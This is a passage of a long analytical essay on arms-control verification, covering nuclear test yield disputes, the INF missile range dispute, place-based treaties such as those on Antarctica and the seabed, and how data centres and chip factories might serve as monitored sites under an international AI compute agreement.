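The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, or roughly 115 to 195 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismographs could be just as accurate once the site had been calibrated. Van der Vink and Paine report that a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could change the CORRTEX result by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also needed the tester's cooperation, so it could not detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine think some officials liked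 it for that reason, because it took time away from work on monitoring a complete ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who said much the same.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test on the other's territory, in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to The Washington Post, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. American officials said that the test had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs, the kind of instrument the US government distrusted, had measured 140. In 2005 Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet side of the experiment, said the yield had been 180. Even without his figure, which is a late recollection, the two teams' results fell on opposite sides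 of the 150-kiloton limit, although both teams knew the time, place and planned yield of the test.

Nobody treated the Nevada test as a violation. By 1988 both governments wanted the treaty to succeed, so a reading of 160 kilotons from a joint experiment did not alarm them, although a similar reading from Kazakhstan had alarmed Washington a few years earlier.

The experiment gave both sides enough confidence to finish new rules, which they signed in June 1990. Each could use the cable method at any of the other's tests above 50 kilotons, send inspectors to any above 35, and record certain tests from three seismic stations inside the other country. The Bush administration had already softened the charge of "likely" violations to a remark about what "past evidence suggested". The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and it entered into force on 11 December.

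By then there were almost no tests left to measure. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October, so the Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the new rules. Soviet and then Russian teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

### A missile with a range of 480 kilometres

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 also depended on a number, since its ban began at a range of 500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile's range as the furthest it could fly before its fuel ran out. This definition hardly mattered for the missiles that existed in 1987, because the treaty listed them by name and inspectors watched both countries destroy them.

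In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new, forbidden cruise missile, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres, 4 per cent below the limit.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how he thought Russia had hidden the range of its 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The missile would have looked legal to anyone who saw only the tests from the mobile launcher.

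In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's launch container to foreign officials and journalists. The United States and its main allies stayed away, correctly arguing that seeing a container proves nothing about the missile's range. But the American evidence was secret, so other governments had to take it on trust. The treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001, and the two sides never agreed on a test that would settle the matter. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

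Ukrainian officials said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, the American account was almost certainly right, although Russia could have changed the missile since 2019. Measurement error mattered little in this dispute, unlike the one over 150 kilotons, because 1,200 kilometres is far from the limit. The missile's range was hard to establish because it can't be seen from the outside, and the owner chooses how far to fly a missile in tests.

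### Zero as a number

Article I of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" instead of setting a numerical limit. The United States reads this as a standard of "zero yield". Several nuclear powers had first wanted to allow very small tests, but they could not agree on how small. Choosing zero ended that dispute, as with "no gas" in Schelling's account.

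The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions but does not define them, so the need to define and measure remains. On the usual reading, scientists may blow up plutonium with chemical explosives as long as they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. An experiment that just crosses that threshold might release less energy than a few kilograms of TNT, inside a steel vessel in a tunnel, and no foreign seismograph would register it.

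That is roughly what the United States has accused Russia of doing. In May 2019 the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* notes that the State Department's compliance report had contained no such charge a month earlier. In December 2015 a senior official had told Congress that only North Korea had carried out a nuclear test with any yield in this century. The change might reflect new intelligence or a new reading of old intelligence, and outsiders cannot tell which. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) describes the department's next report, which also raised doubts about China. China replied that it remained committed to the treaty.

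The charge against China became much more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity to muffle the seismic signal. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. China denied the accusation. The test-ban organisation in Vienna said its network had detected two very small events but that it could not determine their cause from these data. It said both were far below the level of about 500 tons at which it can reliably detect a test.

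They could not settle it because a magnitude of 2.75 could come from either an ordinary quarry blast or a muffled nuclear test. With the constants for Semipalatinsk, the formula converts that magnitude to about five tons, the size of a quarry blast, though western China's rock may differ and the formula is less reliable for such small explosions. But Khalturin and colleagues put a fully decoupled, or muffled, explosion of about five kilotons somewhere between magnitude 3 and 3.5. On that basis, a magnitude of 2.75 could come from a muffled test of several hundred tons or more. The yield is therefore uncertain by a factor of a hundred, compared with a factor of two or three for Soviet tests in the 1980s.

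American scientists are trying to narrow it. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn what a decoupled test looks like from a distance. An inspection of the Chinese site would help more, but states may demand one only after the treaty enters into force. The treaty has 179 ratifications, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, but still lacks several that it requires, including those of the United States and China. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reports that about 250 experts were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia in November 2026.

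The allegations have consequences even without proof. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people took the order to mean explosions and others missile flights. If Russia and China are secretly carrying out tiny tests, "an equal basis" could mean that the United States may do so too. Kommersant's September article describes the major powers' testing moratorium, in place since the 1990s, as in doubt.

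### What a number costs

A government that accepts a numerical limit also needs an agreed way to measure it, an agreed margin of error and a rule for readings close to the line. The negotiators of 1974 understood this, so they wrote an exchange of geological data into the protocol and allowed for slight breaches. But they let the limit take effect without the data, left each government to choose its own correction, and never said how far over 150 kilotons a slight breach could go. Calibrating the two main test sites in 1976 would have been much less trouble than the decade of accusations that followed.

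The margin of error also forces a choice between risking false alarms and risking missed violations. The Air Force's panel preferred false alarms, which is reasonable for people whose job is to catch cheats. But this meant the Soviet Union would have looked to the United States like a violator even if it had kept strictly to 150 kilotons, so it would have gained less from complying. A panel with the opposite preference would have given the Soviet Union room to test above the limit. The treaty did not specify which error to prefer, and each government decided for itself.

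## Did geography make these treaties work, or did they ban what nobody wanted?

No government is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in Antarctica, on the deep ocean floor or in orbit. Clear boundaries may have made the treaties covering these places easy to agree on and keep. But the armed forces may have had so little use for these places that governments gave up nothing by keeping nuclear weapons out. Governments may also have been able to check on one another there without exposing secrets.

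If boundaries made these treaties work, negotiators of new agreements should look for more such boundaries. But if the treaties worked because they banned things of low military value, even an excellent boundary will fail when it surrounds something a government badly wants.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that bans on taking war into new domains, such as the Moon and Antarctica, succeeded only where there was a clear focal point and the weapons had little military value. Because the successful bans had both advantages, it is impossible to tell from them alone which one mattered.

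### The critics' case

Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, thought the superpowers avoided limits that would require them to give anything up. In *New Roads to Disarmament*, Myrdal (1967) called the test ban and the space treaty "non-armament" rather than disarmament. She listed the measures then under discussion in Geneva. A complete test ban, an end to making nuclear material for weapons, and limits on missiles and missile defences would all have required sacrifices from the nuclear powers. The superpowers gave unconditional support only to the non-proliferation treaty, which mainly restricted other countries.

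Myrdal called her 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament*. Mary Kaldor, a scholar of war writing for Uppsala University (2026), explains that Myrdal thought disarmament was a game to the superpowers but deadly serious to other countries.

The American lawyers Firmage and Henry made a similar complaint in *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), writing that governments had secured peace for space, the ocean floor and Antarctica while the great powers stayed largely free to continue the arms race. They saw "scant evidence that anyone intended deployment" on the seabed. Purver (2016), in *Canada and the Control of Arms on the Seabed*, agrees that seabed weapons were technically possible but that nobody thought them very valuable. A launcher fixed to the seabed is easier for an enemy to find than a missile submarine, which can hide by moving.

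If governments agree only to what they would have done anyway, perfect compliance is little evidence that the treaty changed their behaviour. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals.

The critics' argument is strongest for the seabed. In Antarctica's case, Musto writes, the United States led the negotiations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons there. That fear does not prove that the Soviet Union planned to do so, but a ban can be useful even when neither government wants a weapon, if each suspects that the other does.

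Myrdal herself thought the space treaty was one of the few cases in which governments had acted early enough to change the direction of a technology. The Soviet Union later worked on a missile that flew part of an orbit, which suggests that weapons in space did have some appeal.

The critics' argument that these treaties banned what nobody wanted fits the 1963 test ban worst, because the United States and the Soviet Union had carried out hundreds of tests in the atmosphere. They could give up atmospheric tests because they could still test underground. Likewise, the seabed treaty let them keep their submarines, and the space treaty let them keep their ballistic missiles. It would be more accurate to say that the superpowers banned what they could do without.

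### What inspectors see besides the weapon

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse arms control partly because inspections can make them less secure. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

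In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal without inspections is possible if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. It is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance.
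- G is what the weapon would gain for the cheat.
- k is the cost of the work.

The left-hand side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 1 for k, 20 for S and 100 for G, the deal is possible only if the watching state has at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting each unsuccessful round of work. If the weapon is worth 50 and the other values stay the same, 11 per cent is enough. Low military value and easy monitoring are therefore not entirely separate explanations, because states need less monitoring when a weapon is worth less.

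Coe and Vaynman assume that the state would build the weapon if there were no deal, since otherwise there would be nothing to negotiate. Firmage and Henry complained that governments had negotiated a ban on seabed weapons they would not have built even without a treaty.

Inspections raise the chance of detecting cheating, but they may also help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. An agreement that depends on inspections needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the agreement, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

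The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Armies and air forces were harder to limit. France wanted inspectors, but British ministers feared inspections would reveal what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for narrower access. At one Soviet factory, the Americans would use a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

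None of Coe and Vaynman's cases is a place-based treaty, but the trade-off helps explain why such treaties differ. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where they had little to spy on, but refused comparable access at home. The United States wanted full access in Antarctica but opposed opening every seabed installation when it had its own listening systems on the ocean floor. Both governments had secret satellites, and neither obtained a right to inspect the other's. Antarctica was easy to inspect because it was nearly empty, an advantage that a treaty covering a crowded military region would not have had.

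### Telling a weapon from a civilian machine

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why some technologies are easier to limit than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when uses are hard to tell apart, but a close look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

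They apply this to 24 weapons technologies and get four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: satellites before 1970, long-range missiles since | Modest prospects: warships and aircraft, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: nuclear technology, with close inspections | Worst prospects: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

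In the worst group, Vaynman and Volpe find only one arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has major verification problems.

Their history of space is especially useful because the technology changed while the place stayed the same. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. A 1966 report said it would be "extremely difficult to conceal" a programme to put bombs in orbit, though a single hidden warhead would be harder to find than a whole programme. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it.

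The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

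A clear boundary was therefore not enough to produce further agreements in space. But satellites also became much more useful to armies in these years, so the critics of the 1960s treaties would have predicted the same failure. Vaynman and Volpe's evidence counts against geography as the explanation, but it doesn't settle whether military value or verification mattered more.

The two studies also differ over why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles' move into underground silos, while rockets for space travel stayed on open launch pads. Both changes would have made it easier to count missiles from above, so both may have contributed.

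### Complicated treaties that worked

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, divide the conditions for success into whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes and the danger that it will start a war or an arms race. Whether a limit can work depends on several things:

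- Clarity: states know exactly what the rule forbids.
- Ability to comply: they are unlikely to break it by accident. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, which helped to end British and German restraint over bombing cities.
- Verification: they can tell whether others are complying.
- Numbers: few states have to agree.

Lamberth and Scharre add that states keep to limits mainly because they fear that a rival will respond in kind. In their account, a clear line is one of several things that help, and states can succeed without it. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed to very complicated limits on missiles and missile defences. They explain that these treaties needed only two parties and limited what each side built in peacetime, whereas armies at war are under more pressure to break rules.

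Military value is the hardest of these factors to test, because a ban's success can be mistaken for evidence that the weapon was never worth much. CNAS says chemical weapons are useful even when they kill nobody, because they force enemy troops to fight in gas masks. Most states have still given them up, so a ban can succeed even when the weapon has military value.

### Latin America and the Arctic

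The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone covers cities, armies and national economies. It followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown the region the danger of hosting a superpower's weapons. The Nobel Prize committee called the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles the driving force behind the treaty. Myrdal (1982), who shared the peace prize with him, praised him in *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* for getting the nuclear powers to promise not to attack the zone's members with nuclear weapons. All five recognised nuclear powers had ratified that promise by 1979.

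A place-based limit can therefore work on inhabited land, but the countries with the most to give up were slow to accept this one. Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment outside full international inspection, and the treaty did not fully bind either until 1994. By then civilian governments had replaced military rule and the two countries had begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites. Cuba, where the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in 1962, did not ratify until 2002.

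The treaty may have given Argentina and Brazil a respectable agreement to join, but domestic politics led them to join it. This fits Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, which, according to New Books Network, argues that domestic political change can make arms control possible.

The Arctic is at least as easy to find on a map as the Antarctic, and people proposed a similar treaty for it from the beginning. Musto cites a 1959 American editorial which argued that a demilitarised Arctic would make it harder for the superpowers to fire missiles at each other. That also gave them a reason to refuse, since the shortest routes between them crossed the Arctic. Both also owned territory there, and their nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades. When the Arctic states set up a council in 1996, they barred it from discussing military matters.

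Two smaller agreements do apply in the Arctic. The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 forbids naval bases and fortifications on a group of Norwegian islands, and the Seabed Treaty covers the floor of the Arctic Ocean beyond the coastal zone. Governments therefore agreed to limit weapons fixed to the Arctic seabed, which they did not need, but refused to limit the submarines they relied on there.

### The Rhineland

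After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. Germany accepted these limits again in the Locarno treaties of 1925, which Britain and Italy guaranteed. The zone had a clear boundary, and troops entering its cities would be easy to see.

On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland and announced it to the German parliament. France and Britain did not use force, and the League of Nations condemned the breach without reversing it. Allied soldiers had occupied part of the zone until 1930, so demilitarization lasted less than six years after they left.

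Coe and Vaynman describe how British ministers worried in 1933 that inspections would show France that Britain's promise under Locarno was "of no use at all". When German troops entered the Rhineland three years later, everyone could see them, but the guarantors were not prepared to fight them.

The Rhineland had as clear a boundary as Antarctica but little else in common with it. It was Germany's own land, it protected an industrial region, and the victors had imposed the ban on troops there after defeating Germany. Even a clear line can fail completely when a government wants to cross it and expects nobody to stop it. The line may still have helped, since a vaguer rule might have let Germany move troops in sooner.

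### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences partly by place. As Firmage and Henry describe it, each side could defend only two areas, one within 150 kilometres of its capital and the other within 150 kilometres of a group of missile silos. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, facing outwards. A radar in the interior could help guide interceptors across a much larger territory.

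In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. But the building was too large to hide, and its position and direction suited early warning much better. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

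The radar's location exposed the breach, but the exception for satellite tracking let Moscow contest the charge for six years. A rule that covered every large radar would have left less to argue about, but it would have restricted satellite tracking, which both sides wanted to keep.

The radar also shows that governments sometimes break a rule for modest gains. Soviet planners seem to have chosen the site largely because building further north, on frozen ground, would have cost more. The lawyer Abram Chayes had argued that the main obstacle to a planned violation is resistance from a government's own officials, and Firmage and Henry had replied that such resistance depends on a risk of detection. The Soviet government built the radar at Krasnoyarsk even though detection was almost certain.

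The National Institute for Public Policy argues that the United States is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the treaty. That describes the quiet handling of leaks from underground nuclear tests fairly well. But the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union over Krasnoyarsk and kept pressing until the Soviets gave way.

### What the cases can show

| Case | Was the line clear? | Did a government want to cross it? | Could others check safely? | Result |
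|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Yes | Little sign, though Washington feared it | Yes | No known nuclear weapons |
| Seabed | Mostly | Little sign | Partly | No known breach |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes in practice | Some interest | Orbits yes, payloads no | No confirmed breach |
| Atmospheric tests by the original parties | Yes | Yes, but they could test underground | Yes | No known tests since 1963 |
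| Latin America | Yes | Argentina and Brazil kept the option open | Yes, with inspectors | Both fully bound in 1994 |
| Arctic | A line was available | Yes | Not for submarines | No general treaty |
| Rhineland | Yes | Yes, strongly | Yes | Germany broke it openly |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Location yes, purpose no | Yes, mainly to save money | Yes, by satellite | Breach found and reversed |

Eight cases are too few, and the judgements in the table too rough, to measure how much each factor contributes, but the cases can rule out some simple explanations. A clear, visible line does not guarantee compliance, since Germany remilitarised the Rhineland despite one. The complicated missile treaties show that states can manage without a simple line. The low value of the banned activities does not fully explain the record either, because the superpowers gave up atmospheric tests, which they had used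 heavily.

The strongest pattern is that place-based limits lasted where governments had another way to meet their military needs. But the cases do not show how many of those governments would have stayed out of the restricted areas without a treaty. The record of place-based limits also looks better than it is because proposals that never became treaties are easy to overlook.

Space may be a better test of whether the treaties themselves restrain states. Western intelligence services reportedly believe that Russia now sees real military value in a nuclear weapon in orbit. If they are right and Russia still holds back, low military value can no longer be the reason.

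## Can data centres and chip factories serve as AI's bounded places?

An AI model is a computer file. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the top openly released models at about a terabyte each, which fits on a portable drive, so no treaty could keep a model within a set area. But the computers that produce it are in particular places. Developers train a leading model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and those chips fill large buildings and come from a handful of factories.

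*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators have turned to AI hardware. Training uses so much power that outsiders may notice it, governments can stop the sale of chips, and the number of operations that chips perform can serve as a measure of what a model can do. If a treaty could treat chip factories and data centres as bounded places, its negotiators might be able to borrow from the treaties on Antarctica or the seabed.

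### A handful of factories

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, but other firms make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration would let states track every new AI chip from the factory to its final site, and halt production wherever tracking failed.

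A chip factory has more in common with a Cold War missile plant than with Antarctica. It is lawful, fixed and too large to hide, and inspectors can count what leaves it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1987 missile treaty, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. AI chips are far easier to carry out of a building than missiles, but their memory and circuits differ from those of the phone chips made on some of the same production lines.

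Much of this chip production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China also has a growing chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated for some years, while Ansari thinks the opportunity is already narrowing.

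Even perfect control of the factories would not cover the chips they have already sold. The research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and Barnett considers chips already sold much harder to track than new ones.

### How cooling equipment gives a data centre away

Researchers often count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal in processing power to one Nvidia H100 chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above that size but may miss smaller ones.

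Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence is a classifier, a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Because the sample had so few small sites, and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues also put the limit for intelligence services at around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

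Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but produces as much heat as a far larger building, so its owner installs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

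Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment, as these figures from Koopmanschap and Barten show:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | Found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

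The smallest of these sites fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt data centre's load looks like that of a medium-sized business with a lot of refrigeration. Foreign governments would also need the electricity company's help to see the records.

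Epoch AI has tried to locate the chips using satellite pictures, building permits and company documents. The large data centres in its public catalogue held 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. The catalogue covers only sites big and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so the other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but this does not show which buildings the chips are in.

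Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit offers little reassurance, because a cluster a tenth that size would already count as very large. Some of the missing chips were probably smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

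### When the owner wants to hide it

The 10-megawatt figure is for a site that nobody is trying to conceal. An owner who wants to hide one can generate power privately or put the chips in a building already expected to give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but do not rule it out. They say that concealment needs more investigation and that what it could achieve is very uncertain.

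Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. Outsiders would struggle to find it once it was running. In most coastal waters, the current would carry the heat away before the surface warmed measurably. Microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, which usually means inside the coastal state's territorial waters, and the Seabed Treaty lets states observe one another's activities only beyond twelve miles. Even within that range, the microphones would pick up an electrical hum much like that of a wind farm or a ship's generator.

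Building such a cluster would attract far more attention, because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that the pods would need. Maintenance would also be a problem, because technicians cannot walk into a sealed pod to reseat a plug. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

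### A lawful building with an unlawful use

Even if satellites and informants found every data centre on Earth, inspectors would still have to find out what each one was being used for. Data centres are lawful almost everywhere, and the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a prohibited model the next, with no change visible from outside. In Antarctica, by contrast, finding a missile base would nearly be enough to establish a breach, because the base itself is prohibited.

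The difficulty is similar to that of the satellite antennas in Antarctica, which serve both scientists and armed forces, but it affects nearly every AI data centre rather than a few pieces of equipment. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI chips have low distinguishability and many uses, and this combination has the worst record in arms control.

Ansari notes that a power meter cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published an estimate of how many false alarms it would produce. Programs that also analyse network traffic and how heavily each chip is used have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, which would still mean about 50 mistakes in every thousand jobs. The accuracy figure comes from data centres whose operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against operators who disguise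 their work.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the job of checking declared data centres from that of ruling out undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent ways to do both:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
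- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

This scheme uses satellite pictures only as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but nobody has yet built or seriously tested many of the technical tools. Ansari likewise finds that, of 20 proposed mechanisms, the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters built into the chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install in enough chips.

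An inspector who can see what a chip is computing may also be able to copy a company's model or learn a military secret. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is therefore severe in a data centre. Baker and colleagues favour methods that would confirm a fact about a computation without revealing the computation itself, but much of the remaining engineering work is on these methods.

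### Drawing the boundary by moving the chips

The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests avoided arguments about an explosion's purpose by having each country declare its test sites. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes a similar approach to AI. It would require states to put every substantial cluster of AI chips in a declared and monitored facility, so a cluster anywhere else would be a breach even if it were switched off.

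Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, as do Barnett and Robi Rahman, whose work on training across many sites is discussed below. Scher and colleagues believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they wrote the draft to stop anyone from building it. Someone less worried about AI might want a weaker agreement, but that agreement would probably still need to establish where the chips are.

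The draft covers any set of chips with more processing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would register the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Smaller clusters would often have to move into larger sites, but their owners could still use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

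"No AI chips outside declared sites" is short enough to pass the first of the four tests for a line, but the definition behind it is more complicated. Chips count together if they share a building, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has linked them to work on the same task. The rule about place also contains a threshold of 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues chose partly because few private individuals own that many. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to do the amount of training that the draft prohibits, and they accept that the number might have to fall to eight.

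An outsider would struggle to detect a breach. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is 625 times smaller than the 10,000 that satellites reliably find. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, about the size of a wardrobe, already exceeds it. To find clusters this small, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and searches. Scher and colleagues set out a timetable in which authorities locate clusters above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth day and those between 16 and 100 within two years. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's own text, which gives states 120 days to find and move them all.

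The boundary would also stop being useful unless states kept adjusting it. Scher and colleagues use one estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. In about two years, at that rate, 1,000 chips could do what takes 10,000 today, so the same work could move from a cluster that satellites can find to one that they probably can't. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, including work on more efficient training. No place-based Cold War treaty had to restrict science to keep its boundary useful.

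Moving the chips would give inspectors a known list of buildings to watch, but they would still need to know what the chips were doing. Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites, along with cameras and sensors, and would order the chips switched off if they could not establish what was running. Barnett adds that the scheme suits training much better than the everyday running of a finished model, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If somebody had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch even very small clusters.

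### Who would have to agree, and what they would give up

The Antarctic Treaty began with twelve states, including every government active on the continent. An agreement on chips would need to include nearly every country that can buy them. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, bar sales of chips to countries that stayed out, and use sanctions if necessary. Barnett thinks other governments could manage a few holdouts through pressure, but not if the holdouts had acquired large numbers of chips. Governments that saw an agreement coming might also stockpile chips.

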